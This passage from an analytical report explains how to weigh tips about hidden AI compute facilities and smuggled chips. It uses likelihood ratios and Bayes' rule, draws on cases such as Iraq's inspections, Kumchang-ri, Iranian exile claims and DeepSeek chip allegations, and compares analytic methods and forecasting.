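A document's lack of obvious mistakes is now weaker evidence that it is genuine. Suppose 90% of genuine invoices contain no obvious mistakes, and 30% of forged ones used to contain none. A clean invoice then had a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 30 = 3 in favour of being genuine. If AI raises the share of clean forgeries to 80%, the ratio falls to about 1.1. These percentages are invented, but the direction of the change is hard to dispute. Technical detail loses value as evidence in the same way, and it was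 one of the main reasons analysts gave for believing Curveball.

Detection software may make up some of the difference. Mulligan notes that methods for spotting fake images are improving, but so are methods for evading them. He also cites an AI model that separated liars from truth-tellers from their faces with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects worse results in the field. The model also couldn't help with a broker whom the analyst has never seen.

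### From a grade to a likelihood ratio

A grade describes a source's record and how believable a claim looks, but not how much more often true claims receive that grade than false ones. To turn a grade into a likelihood ratio, an analyst needs an archive of graded reports whose truth somebody later established. In this invented archive of 200 reports about hidden sites, 40 proved true:

| | Proved true | Proved false |
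|---|---|---|
| Graded C3 | 12 | 24 |
| Other grades | 28 | 136 |
| Total | 40 | 160 |

Evaluators gave a C3 to 30% of the true reports (12 of 40) and 15% of the false ones (24 of 160), so the likelihood ratio of a C3 is 2. Before seeing the grade, an analyst would give a report from this archive a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. The C3 doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. In an archive where half of all reports proved true, a C3 with the same ratio would raise the chance to 67%. A fixed table that converts each grade into a probability would be wrong for at least one of the two archives.

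A source's accuracy rate isn't a likelihood ratio either. One military data standard defines "not usually reliable" as less than 70% accurate over time. But a source can reach 90% accuracy by mostly reporting what everyone expects, and still be wrong whenever they report a secret building.

The number in a grade can also lead to double counting, because it already reflects other information. If the analyst raises the broker's claim from a 4 to a 3 because of the chillers in the satellite picture, and then multiplies the odds by the picture's likelihood ratio, the analyst has counted the picture twice.

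No public archive of this kind exists for hidden AI compute. Even a secret one might be biased, because inspectors can confirm a true report by finding the site, while many false reports stay unresolved. Until better data is available, an F6 grade should have a likelihood ratio of about 1, which leaves the claim as probable as the average report of its kind.

The 0.5% calculated earlier for the building is a different starting point, because it doesn't account for any report. To update it, the analyst has to estimate how likely the broker would be to name this building if the cards were there, and how likely if they weren't. The second estimate has to allow for invention, honest mistakes and repeated gossip, and for the fact that a false story could have named any of the fifty buildings.

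## How often do reports of hidden facilities prove false?

No dataset shows how many reports of hidden AI facilities have been true, because almost no one has been able to check one. An analyst who can't judge the broker's reliability still needs a base rate, and has to take it from weapons cases in which someone eventually checked. In those cases the building or tunnel usually existed, but the people who reported it were often wrong about what was inside.

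### False, unconfirmed and never checked

A report is false if someone has established that what it describes isn't there. It is unconfirmed if someone has looked without settling the question, and unchecked if no one has looked. People tend to call all three "unsubstantiated", and an analyst who counts them together can get almost any rate of falsehood.

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Britain gave UN inspectors intelligence on 19 sites, according to *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, part of the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war. The inspectors visited seven of the sites, partly examined another and surveyed one more with ground-penetrating radar. They found material connected with Iraq's banned programmes at two of the seven, only conventional munitions at one and nothing at three. They took samples at the remaining site.

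A tip counts as right here if the site held anything connected with a banned programme. By the time the inspectors left, two tips had proved right, four had proved wrong and 13 were unsettled. The share of wrong tips was therefore between 21% (4 of 19) and 89% (17 of 19). Most sets of reports about hidden sites leave a range like this, and it's often wider.

### Iraq, 2002–03

The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in Iraq between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out another 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Most of these inspections were at places the inspectors already knew, such as laboratories and missile factories, so 411 is the wrong denominator for calculating how often tips proved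 false.

Blix later recalled that governments had suggested about 100 sites, and that his teams had time for about 30. *Blix's Final Words to Security Council on Iraq Are of Caution* (Los Angeles Times, 2003) quotes his last report to the Security Council, in which he said that "only in three cases did we find anything", and that none of the finds related to weapons of mass destruction. The article also reports US officials' claim that UNMOVIC had visited only 10% of the suspected sites the CIA had identified, so the CIA's own list may have been much longer.

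An IAEA article lists the three finds as a stash of nuclear documents, some missile boosters and several empty chemical warheads. But Blix has also said that his inspectors found the warheads on their own, at a depot Iraq had declared. If so, only two finds came from tips.

British officials were more generous and counted results at four of the ten British sites they believed UNMOVIC had visited. Blix thought they should have asked what a "hit" was. The success rate of much the same tips depends heavily on the answer:

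| What counts as a success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A banned weapon, at any site visited on a tip | 0 of about 30 | 0% |
| Anything relevant, at any site visited on a tip | 2 or 3 of about 30 | 7–10% |
| Any result, at the British sites, as British officials counted | 4 of 10 | 40% |

None of these rows is simply wrong. The British leads concerned documents, equipment and people as well as weapons, so a lead that took inspectors to hidden documents may have been accurate. But the governments that passed on the leads wanted to know whether Iraq had banned weapons, and the leads did not help answer that question.

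The zero in the first row is also weaker evidence than it looks. If thirty independent tips all failed, we could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 10%. But these tips weren't independent. Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks years earlier, so every tip about a current stock had to fail, and the thirty failures are closer to one observation than to thirty. Under an AI treaty, tips about one government's secret programme would also tend to succeed or fail together. Tips about smugglers should be more independent, since one broker's honesty has little to do with another's.

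When the inspectors left Iraq, nobody could yet call the weapons claims false, and it took an invasion to show that they were. The Iraq Inquiry records that Blix told the Security Council on 14 February that "one must not jump to the conclusion" that the missing weapons existed, but that he couldn't rule it out either. He changed his mind only at the end of May. By then, he explains in an account published by the Carnegie Endowment (2004), the occupying powers had questioned large numbers of scientists and officials and offered rewards for tips about weapons stores, without getting a single lead. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, he also said he thought American teams had probably been to all the remaining sites and hadn't found them very helpful.

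Before then, believers could explain away each empty site. A British defence intelligence note of February 2003, which the Iraq Inquiry quotes, claimed for example that Iraq kept banned material in one place for no more than 24 hours. The same claim about a hidden data centre would be much harder to believe, because ten thousand cards are far too heavy to move every day and are useless without power and cooling at the next place. Blix made a similar point about missiles, saying that a few hours' warning was enough to remove papers or vials but not to dismantle a missile programme.

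The accuracy of the tips also varied by source. Tips from one British source matched the inspectors' discoveries reasonably well, while those from the others apparently led nowhere. Blix was especially wary of defectors. Even Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, whose defection in 1995 exposed a great deal about past weapons work, didn't lead anybody to a hidden weapon. An average accuracy rate across all these sources would be too low for the one good source and too high for the rest, including Curveball.

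### Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 American newspapers reported that North Korea was digging a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres from its main nuclear centre at Yongbyon. US intelligence agencies suspected that it would hold a reactor or a plutonium extraction plant, in breach of a 1994 agreement that froze the North's nuclear programme. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) records one argument for a nuclear purpose, that a water-storage dam must be meant for reactors, but people build dams for many other reasons.

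The story was open to doubt from the start. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Kenneth Quinones argued that members of the US intelligence community had leaked it to influence policy. Quinones had been the State Department's desk officer for North Korea and had travelled there extensively. He pointed out that the country puts all kinds of facilities underground, and he recommended an inspection before anybody drew conclusions. His point about other underground facilities is the more useful one for an analyst because it concerns the likelihood ratio, and a tunnel is poor evidence of a reactor in a country that digs tunnels for so many other purposes.

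The United States needed months to gain access to the site. American envoys spent 12 hours in talks in Pyongyang in November 1998 and left without acceptable terms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*. North Korean officials then said the site was for storing food and asked for US$300 million to show it, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. They dropped the demand in March 1999. The Arms Control Association reports that the United States agreed to a pilot project to help grow potatoes and continued to send large quantities of food, which it insisted was purely humanitarian. NTI puts the food that followed at 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million.

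Fourteen Americans visited the North Korean site in May 1999 and found a large, empty, unfinished tunnel complex. State Department spokesman James Rubin announced the finding but added that construction hadn't reached the stage at which anybody would expect equipment to be there, according to the statement reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) prints the formal report of 25 June, in which the team concluded that the tunnels held no reactor or plutonium plant and were the wrong size and shape for a reactor, although North Korea could convert them with substantial changes. A second team found the site unchanged a year later, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

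The tunnel was real, but a claim that it held nuclear equipment would have been false. Whether the North intended it for nuclear work is still unknown, because inspectors cannot check a plan that has been abandoned. In a briefing transcribed by the U.S. State Department, a journalist asked Rubin whether the suspicions had been founded, and he declined to judge. He said that regular visits would also deter the North from misusing the site later, but if they did, they prevented the activity that would have confirmed the suspicion.

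The months of refusal turned out to be weak evidence of a hidden facility. North Korea haggled over access to an empty tunnel, and Blix recalled Iraqi officials in the 1990s arguing over how many inspectors could enter a house that proved to be empty. He suspected that pride was a large part of the reason. A Chinese company that refuses access may similarly be protecting customers, or may dislike being told what to do.

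### Iran's exiles

The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) is an exile group that wants to overthrow the Iranian government, so it has a strong motive to accuse Iran of secret nuclear work. Some of its accusations have been right and others wrong.

In August 2002 the NCRI told reporters in Washington about secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. It had the location of Natanz right but mistakenly described the site as a plant for making nuclear fuel. In December, analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, concluded from satellite images that the site was probably for uranium enrichment. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and saw a pilot plant with more than a hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, beside huge underground halls meant for many thousands more.

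Natanz was secret but not clearly illegal. Under the rules then in force, Iran didn't have to declare a plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Many observers suspect that a foreign intelligence service gave the NCRI the information, though the exile group credits its own network inside Iran. If the observers are right, the success is better evidence of that service's reliability than of the NCRI's, and an analyst grading the NCRI's next claim shouldn't give it full credit for Natanz.

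The group was right again in February 2003, when it named the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran. Iran delayed the IAEA's sampling and renovated the building, but the samples still contained traces of enriched uranium. Iran later admitted testing centrifuges there.

The NCRI's later claims were less credible. In September 2010 it reported a secret enrichment site in tunnels near Abyek, west of Tehran. US officials replied that they had known about the tunnels for years and had no reason to think they were nuclear. In February 2015, during negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, the NCRI said Iran was testing advanced centrifuges under a complex in Tehran it called Lavizan-3. It showed a photograph of a heavy door that supposedly protected the laboratory. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher at the Middlebury Institute in California, and his colleagues found that the picture came from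 the website of an Iranian company that sells such doors. They also identified the complex as the premises of a firm that makes identity documents.

This is strong evidence against the claim, because a group with a real photograph would not need to take one from a catalogue. It is not quite proof, since the analysts worked from outside and a secret room could in principle exist beneath an ordinary printing works. It is still reasonable to count Lavizan-3 as false.

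Scoring these four claims as two true and two false would not show that the NCRI is right half the time. The group has made many other allegations about Iranian sites, most of them less famous, and these four are included because people remember them. The trend is also discouraging. A group that becomes famous for one disclosure has a strong incentive to produce another, whether or not it still has access.

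### DeepSeek's chips

The best-known allegations about hidden AI compute concern DeepSeek. They differ in what they say, and their status differs too.

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which US rules barred from China. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the Hopper generation, of which only about 10,000 were H100s. Most of the others were weaker models that Nvidia had designed for China and could sell there legally at the time. The founder of SemiAnalysis had posted the figure of 50,000 in November 2024, so Wang may have been repeating it and mistaking the legal chips for banned H100s.

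DeepSeek has said that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a chip made for China. A company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one training run, so this doesn't contradict the larger figure, though people often treat it as if it does. Nobody outside the company has published an inventory of its chips, so the larger figure remains unchecked.

The December 2025 allegation was more specific. According to The Cipher Brief, The Information reported that DeepSeek was training its next model on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. Smugglers had allegedly set up "phantom" data centres in Southeast Asia, removed the chips after inspections, and carried the hardware into China in suitcases. A traveller can carry chips or circuit boards in a suitcase, but hardly a complete eight-chip server. The suitcase detail may have been garbled in retelling, and it isn't a good reason to reject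 the rest of the report.

Nvidia replied that it had seen "no substantiation" of phantom data centres built to deceive it, had received no tips about them, and follows up every tip it gets. But Nvidia would also have seen no substantiation if smugglers were fooling its inspectors, so the reply makes the story only a little less likely to be true. Nvidia didn't say that it knew which chips DeepSeek was using.

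In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, which were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips, so outsiders can't tell whether the official had separate intelligence or shared a source with The Information. The recent study of numerical patterns in Chinese models doesn't settle the matter, because it can't show where the chips were. Neither Blackwell allegation has been publicly confirmed or disproved.

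Courts settle some smuggling allegations, but they seldom establish where the chips end up. The Houston company Hao Global and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. According to The Cipher Brief, Chinese sources had wired more than $50 million to fund the scheme. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China. At about $25,000 each, the price implied by other cases in its database, they would be worth around $44 million. The allegation was true, but anyone who assumed that all $160 million worth of chips was running in China would have overestimated the amount by a factor of almost four. Epoch AI says that most of the allegations it counted have not been proven in court.

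### Why tip statistics don't answer the question

Large reporting schemes keep better records, which seem to show that few tips are useful. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices financial markets and pays people whose information leads to large penalties. In the 2024 financial year it received 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people, or about one person for every 530 tips.

A tip can be accurate and still earn no award, so we can't conclude that 99.8% of the tips were false. The SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, so an accurate tip about a small fraud earns nothing. Investigations take years, so most of the 47 had sent their tips long before 2024. Some tips describe conduct that is unpleasant but legal, or that the SEC already knows about. Others are probably true but too vague to investigate.

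Even the total is misleading, because two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips. Without those, the ratio would be about one award for every 230 tips. A reward scheme for chip smuggling, such as the one in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, could easily produce similar figures. BIS could use them to estimate how many staff it needs to read the tips, but they would be of very little help in judging how far to believe any one tip.

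### The outcomes together

| Claim | Source type | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq: banned weapons or related material at about 30 sites | Intelligence agencies, using satellites, defectors and informants | UN inspections, then occupation | No banned weapons; relevant material at two or three sites |
| Kumchang-ri: underground nuclear site | Intelligence agencies, through leaks | Two US visits | Tunnels real, no nuclear equipment, purpose unresolved |
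| Natanz (2002) | Exile group, perhaps relaying an agency | Satellite images, IAEA visit | True, but the group misdescribed the plant |
| Kalaye Electric (2003) | Exile group | IAEA samples | True |
| Abyek tunnels (2010) | Exile group | US officials' existing intelligence | Tunnels real, nuclear purpose unsupported |
| Lavizan-3 (2015) | Exile group | Outside analysts | Almost certainly false |
| Hao Global: chips smuggled to China | Prosecutors | Guilty plea | True, but much of the hardware may not have arrived |
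| DeepSeek: 50,000 H100s | Industry executive | None published | Unchecked; a similar estimate has mostly legal chips |
| DeepSeek: smuggled Blackwells | Unnamed sources in the press, unnamed official | Nvidia's denial | Unconfirmed |

Claims that a site existed proved true much more often than claims about its use. There were tunnels at Kumchang-ri and Abyek, and a complex in Tehran. People can see a roof or a tunnel entrance from a road or in satellite images, but they guess the rest from what they fear or hope. This suggests that the analyst should give much more weight to the broker's claim that the building exists than to the claim that an AI laboratory is using it.

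### Which way the record is biased

Governments don't choose at random which reports to check. The United States had to negotiate for months and provide a politically awkward amount of food to see one tunnel, and no government would do that for a report that already looked implausible. The reports that get checked should therefore be more likely than average to be true. But a state with something to hide may refuse access to the places where the reports are true, which would make the checked reports less likely than average to be true.

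The effect can be larger than it seems. Suppose analysts receive 100 reports and inspectors check 30 of them, and six (20%) prove true. If the other 70 are mostly implausible and only 5% of them are true, the rate for all 100 is 9.5%. If the other 70 include the well-guarded sites and 40% of them are true, the overall rate is 34%. Both rates are consistent with the same inspection results. Iraq is unusual because the occupiers could visit the remaining sites, which made the record look worse.

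People are also more likely to remember false reports than accurate ones. Everybody in the field knows about the false reports of Iraqi weapons because they helped to start a war, whereas an accurate tip that a government handles quietly may stay secret for decades. Intelligence agencies were right about the reactor that Syria was secretly building before Israel bombed it in 2007, but people seldom mention that case when they argue that such agencies can't be trusted.

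Sites that nobody reported are missing from the record. Blix admitted that before the 1991 Gulf War the IAEA hadn't known about Iraq's undeclared nuclear installations, and said that to his knowledge the CIA and Israel's Mossad hadn't either. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The stronger system that followed has had no known major failures, and its inspectors rely partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret facilities. A high rate of false reports doesn't mean that hidden facilities are rare. Even tips that are mostly wrong can be worth having if checking them takes few enough resources.

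Nuclear cases may also be a poor guide to reports about chips. Only a few states have built secret enrichment plants, whereas smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China and dealers sell them openly. A report of restricted chips should therefore be more likely to be true than a report of secret centrifuges, though widespread smuggling lends less support to a report of ten thousand chips in one building.

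### A range for each type of source

The ranges below are judgements, not calculations. They apply to reports that name a particular place or transaction, before anybody has checked the details. "Substantially true" means the main claim is right even if some numbers are wrong. The remaining reports include half-true ones as well as inventions.

| Type of source | Share likely to prove substantially true | Main reason |
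|---|---|---|
| Second-hand rumour from an unknown or untested source | 2–15% | No checked cases; almost certainly worse than the sources below |
| Exile group, competitor or other accuser with a motive and some access | 10–40% | The NCRI's early successes and later failures |
| Intelligence agency's tip about a named site | 10–50% | Iraq and Kumchang-ri on one side, Syria on the other |
| Press report based on several unnamed people | 30–70% | Reporters check their sources, but the DeepSeek claims remain open |
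| Press investigation or indictment based on records that others can check | 70–95% | Guilty pleas such as Hao Global's; Epoch AI assumes 80% accuracy for its cases |

The bottom row mostly covers chip diversion, which leaves invoices and shipping records. We have no comparable set of cases for completed secret AI facilities, so an analyst should use the lower half of each range for a claim that a large site is running, and an even lower value for a claim about what it is training.

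The broker belongs in the top row. He is an untested source whose words have passed through three people, and he describes a large site in use, so about 5% is a fair starting point, and 10% would be generous but defensible. Either figure already accounts for his claim, so the analyst can't raise it on the grounds that he named the building.

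## How are weak signals combined into one probability?

The 5% probability for the broker's story doesn't include evidence from other sources. A customs record may look odd, or a new satellite picture may show chillers. Neither would prove much by itself, but together they could raise the probability enough to justify an inspection. The analyst can combine them using Bayes' rule.

### Bayes' rule in odds

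The rule is simplest in odds, the ratio of the chance that a claim is true to the chance that it is false. A probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

- Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after counting the new evidence. In the earlier example, a picture of new chillers had a likelihood ratio of 3, so it would raise the odds on the broker's claim from 1:19 to 3:19, which is a probability of 3 ÷ 22, or about 14%. These odds become the prior odds for the next piece of evidence.

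The rule can also show whether two estimates are consistent. The building the broker named had a probability of about 0.5% before anyone mentioned it. For his report to raise that to 5%, it must have a likelihood ratio of about 10. A ratio of 100 would raise it to 33%, far above the 2–15% suggested earlier for second-hand rumours, so an analyst who chose that ratio would need a good reason.

### A worked example with a million sites

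This example is invented. A country has a million industrial sites and 100 of them are covert facilities, so the prior for a named site is 1 in 10,000. (The prior for the broker's building was higher because most industrial sites lack the space or power for ten thousand cards.) The analyst then learns three things about one site:

- A rumour names it. Rumours name 10% of covert facilities and 0.1% of innocent sites, a ratio of 100.
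- Trade records show an anomaly, such as servers at an implausible price. Half of covert facilities have one, and so do 10% of innocent sites, a ratio of 5.
- The site has an unusual pattern of heat and power use. So do 60% of covert facilities and 10% of innocent sites, a ratio of 6.

| Evidence so far | Covert facilities that match | Innocent sites that match | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
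| Rumour | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Rumour and trade anomaly | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| All three | 3 | 10 | 23% |

Counting sites gives the same answer as multiplying odds, and some evidence suggests that it helps people reason. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which intelligence analysts gave probabilities for two alternatives in each of eight problems and then chose between them. Only 53% of the analysts always chose the alternative they had rated more probable. After brief training with sampling trees, which are diagrams that divide up cases much as the table does, 83% did.

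Now suppose the rumour began when somebody noticed the strange trade record. The rumour's ratio of 100 already reflects that record, so the analyst has counted it twice. Removing the factor of 5 reduces the probability from 23% to about 6%.

Even 6% may be too high. That figure is right if the person who started the rumour knew something beyond the trade record, such as a driver's account of the delivery. If that person had only the trade record, the rumour can't be better evidence than the record, so the analyst should keep the record's 5 and drop the rumour's 100, which gives 0.3%. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on the false positives that generative AI produces in science, expresses the general point as an inequality from information theory, in which each step from the original data to a polished exhibit can lose information about the truth but can't add any.

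### Which inputs matter most

The next table keeps the ratios of 5 and 6, treats all three signals as independent again, and varies the other two inputs.

| Prior | Rumour's ratio 10 | Rumour's ratio 100 | Rumour's ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 75% | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 23% | 75% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 23% |

A tenfold error in the prior has the same effect as a tenfold error in the rumour's ratio, because the rule multiplies them. The trade anomaly matters less because its ratio is less uncertain. Raising that ratio from 3 to 8 raises the probability only from 15% to 32%. An analyst with a spare week should probably use it to find out what the broker saw, since measuring the roof's temperature more exactly would change the probability little.

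The calculation is easier with logarithms, because multiplying likelihood ratios becomes adding their logarithms. The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of a likelihood ratio the weight of evidence. In base 10, the rumour has a weight of 2, the trade anomaly 0.7 and the heat pattern 0.8, for a total of 3.5. A site with a prior of 1 in 10,000 needs a total of 4 to reach even odds. Three independent signals with ratios of 5 each have a combined weight of only 2.1, so without a rumour they would leave the site's probability at about 1%.

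### Estimating a ratio with little data

Without an archive of old cases, the analyst can still estimate the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio separately. The probability of seeing a signal at an innocent site can often be measured, because innocent sites are plentiful. If 10 out of 100 ordinary buildings of similar size show the heat pattern, the rate among innocent sites is about 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 18%. If the analyst estimates that 60% of covert facilities show the pattern, the likelihood ratio is about 3 to 12.

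Small samples can make the ratio badly misleading. If an analyst checks only 20 innocent buildings and none shows the pattern, the ratio looks infinite. But as many as 14% of all innocent buildings could easily show the pattern, which would make the ratio about 4.

The comparison must also be with buildings on similar estates, because a national average would make chillers among food plants look more suspicious than they are. As *Phantom Evidence* puts it, evidence "lives in the denominator". If innocent sites produce a signal as often as covert ones, the signal is worthless however many examples an analyst collects.

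The probability that a covert facility shows a given sign is harder to estimate, because analysts have to use data from declared data centres, whose owners never tried to hide them. A concealed site would presumably show fewer signs. If 30% of covert facilities showed the heat pattern instead of 60%, the pattern's likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 3. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods. An agency could learn more by testing its sensors on a data centre whose operator had agreed to hide it.

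For a rumour, both probabilities are largely guesses, and nobody can really tell a ratio of 5 from a ratio of 6, so it makes sense to use coarse ratios such as 3, 10, 30 and 100. If a hoax or a mistaken address would produce the same report for 1% of innocent sites, the ratio can't exceed 100, however detailed the report is.

### Signals with a common origin

Multiplying ratios is correct only if the signals are independent, both among covert facilities and among innocent sites. To check this, the analyst can write each signal's origin beside it, group signals that have the same origin, and give each group a single ratio. The analyst then multiplies the ratios of different groups together. Heat and power use share one ratio in the example because a thermal camera and a power meter largely measure the same thing.

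Each further signal in a correlated group adds less evidence than the one before. By a common approximation, *n* signals with an average correlation *r* are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten signals are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to less than 2. If each of the ten had a likelihood ratio of 5, the approximation would give a combined ratio of about 19, compared with almost 10 million if they were treated as independent.

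Two signals with different origins can still be dependent if the same innocent activity produces both. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 innocent sites named in rumours in the worked example are lawful data centres. All 50 have the heat pattern, and 30 have odd-looking server imports. Among the other 950 sites, 50 have the heat pattern and 70 have odd imports, and the two signals are unrelated. Each signal still appears at 100 of the 1,000 sites, as before, but about 34 sites now have both, instead of the 10 in the table. The combined probability therefore falls from 23% to 8%. The analyst can avoid the error of treating the signals as independent by making "lawful data centre" a separate hypothesis, with its own prior and its own ratios.

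Future verification systems would have the same problem. Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers for checking an AI agreement: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Much of the independence is real, since a flaw in the chips wouldn't stop an engineer from talking. But the last three layers depend heavily on people, and a government that frightened its engineers could weaken all three at once. An interview and a whistleblower's report may also repeat the same office gossip, in which case they belong in one group.

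### Scanning thousands of sites

An agency with no rumour to follow might scan a whole region for suspicious heat. Suppose the region has 20,000 industrial sites, two of them covert, and the test flags 90% of covert sites and 1% of innocent ones. On average it will flag 1.8 covert sites and 200 innocent ones. A flagged site therefore has less than a 1% chance of being covert, even though the test has a likelihood ratio of 90.

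The same test would be very informative about the broker's building, solely because its prior is different. A flag would raise the probability from 5% to 83%.

Applying a second, equally accurate test to the flagged sites would leave about 1.6 covert facilities and two innocent ones still flagged, if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. Their mistakes would probably be related, though, because a cryptocurrency mine, for example, would trigger both a heat test and a power test.

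*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes a screen for AI-oriented data centres with a similar weakness in its data. Public evidence confirmed only a few such sites, and the unconfirmed ones weren't necessarily ordinary. The researchers trained decision trees with a method that treats the unconfirmed sites as unlabelled, and tested the model on companies it had not seen. They describe the result as a way to find groups of sites where AI evidence is more common than average, and don't use it to give a definite yes or no.

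Using a wide scan to choose 200 sites out of 20,000 for a closer look is sensible and saves a great deal of work, provided nobody treats the 200 as suspects. But they trained their model on sites with public information about equipment, and a covert operator publishes as little as possible, so a similar screen might rank its facility low.

Looking for many kinds of anomaly at one site also produces false alarms. Suppose the analyst checks the logistics company for 20 unrelated anomalies, each of which appears by chance at 5% of innocent companies. An innocent company would have a 64% chance of showing at least one, so finding an anomaly could have a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.6. Analysts should write down what they would consider suspicious before they open the records.

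### Competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have long taught a different method, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA devised. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. The analyst rates how consistent each item is with each explanation, from −2 to 2, adds up only the negative ratings, and judges the explanation with the least evidence against it to be the most likely.

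Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) show in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* that ACH ranks an explanation with four ratings of 2 and one of −2 below an explanation with three zeros, a 1 and a −1, because it counts only the evidence against each explanation. ACH also leaves out how probable each explanation was beforehand. "Covert facility" and "lawful data centre" are both consistent with chillers, heat and imported servers, so ACH would rate them about equal even if lawful data centres were a hundred times more common. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that ACH departs from Bayes' rule when the prior probabilities are far from equal, and in a search for rare sites they are extremely unequal.

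ACH has done poorly in experiments. Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use it or to work in their own way. The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a detained man belonged to, from the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. Those who used ACH were better at recognising which facts were useful, but the others were slightly more accurate. The participants had only 14 months' experience on average, so more experienced analysts might do better with it.

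Karvetski and Mandel ran a test closer to the broker's case. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether gang members or street artists were responsible for graffiti, using Admiralty-graded evidence from informants. Each participant had first put a probability on grades such as C3 and F3, so the researchers could calculate what Bayes' rule implied from that person's own numbers. The ACH group was no more consistent than the control group, and both groups changed their minds less than the rule required. In another experiment they cite, ACH users rated two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and making the overlap more obvious made the error worse.

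ACH's defenders can fairly reply that its main purpose is to make analysts consider explanations they would otherwise ignore. Neither experiment tested whether it does this, because the researchers supplied the explanations. An analyst can keep Heuer's table and replace each consistency rating with the probability of seeing that evidence if the explanation were true. The analyst then needs only a prior probability for each explanation to apply Bayes' rule.

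### Pooling forecasters, and simulation

Mandel and colleagues found a much larger improvement by processing the analysts' answers afterwards. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. Together, the two steps cut the average error by 61%.

The adjustment helps because people tend to give separate possibilities probabilities that add up to more than 100%. An analyst might give 30% to a covert facility in the broker's building, 50% to a lawful data centre, 30% to a cryptocurrency mine and 40% to a cold store. These add up to 150%. The simplest correction is to divide each by 1.5, which reduces the probability of a covert facility to 20%.

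An agency can average analysts' estimates in several ways, and the choice can matter. If five analysts give the broker's claim 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the mean is 19%, the median is 10%, and averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 12%. The 60% estimate accounts for most of the difference, so the agency should choose its method before it sees the answers.

Averaging cancels only the errors that differ between people. If the broker invented his story and all five analysts believe it, their average will be too high whatever method the agency uses. They should at least write down their estimates before they talk. Discussion can still help after that. In *Not So Fast*, the company Good Judgment, which supplies forecasts by "superforecasters" (people with exceptional forecasting records), cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals.

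Simulation addresses a different problem, uncertainty in the inputs. In the worked example, an analyst might put the prior between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 3,000, the rumour's likelihood ratio between 30 and 300, the trade anomaly's between 3 and 8, and the heat pattern's between 3 and 12. The combined probability is 0.9% with all the low values and 91% with all the high ones. If each range is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, most of the probabilities calculated from repeated random draws would fall between 5% and 65%.

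The narrower range is correct only if the errors in the four inputs are independent. An analyst who is too suspicious in general will set all four too high. Epoch AI faced a similar problem in its smuggling model, which split 2025 into three periods. Independent draws for each period would have partly cancelled out and made the range for the year too narrow, so Epoch AI applied one shared random shock to all three.

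### Language models as forecasters

Language models improved enough at forecasting between 2025 and 2026 that an agency might reasonably ask them to help. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, answers the same questions as ten professional forecasters. A score below zero means the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer.

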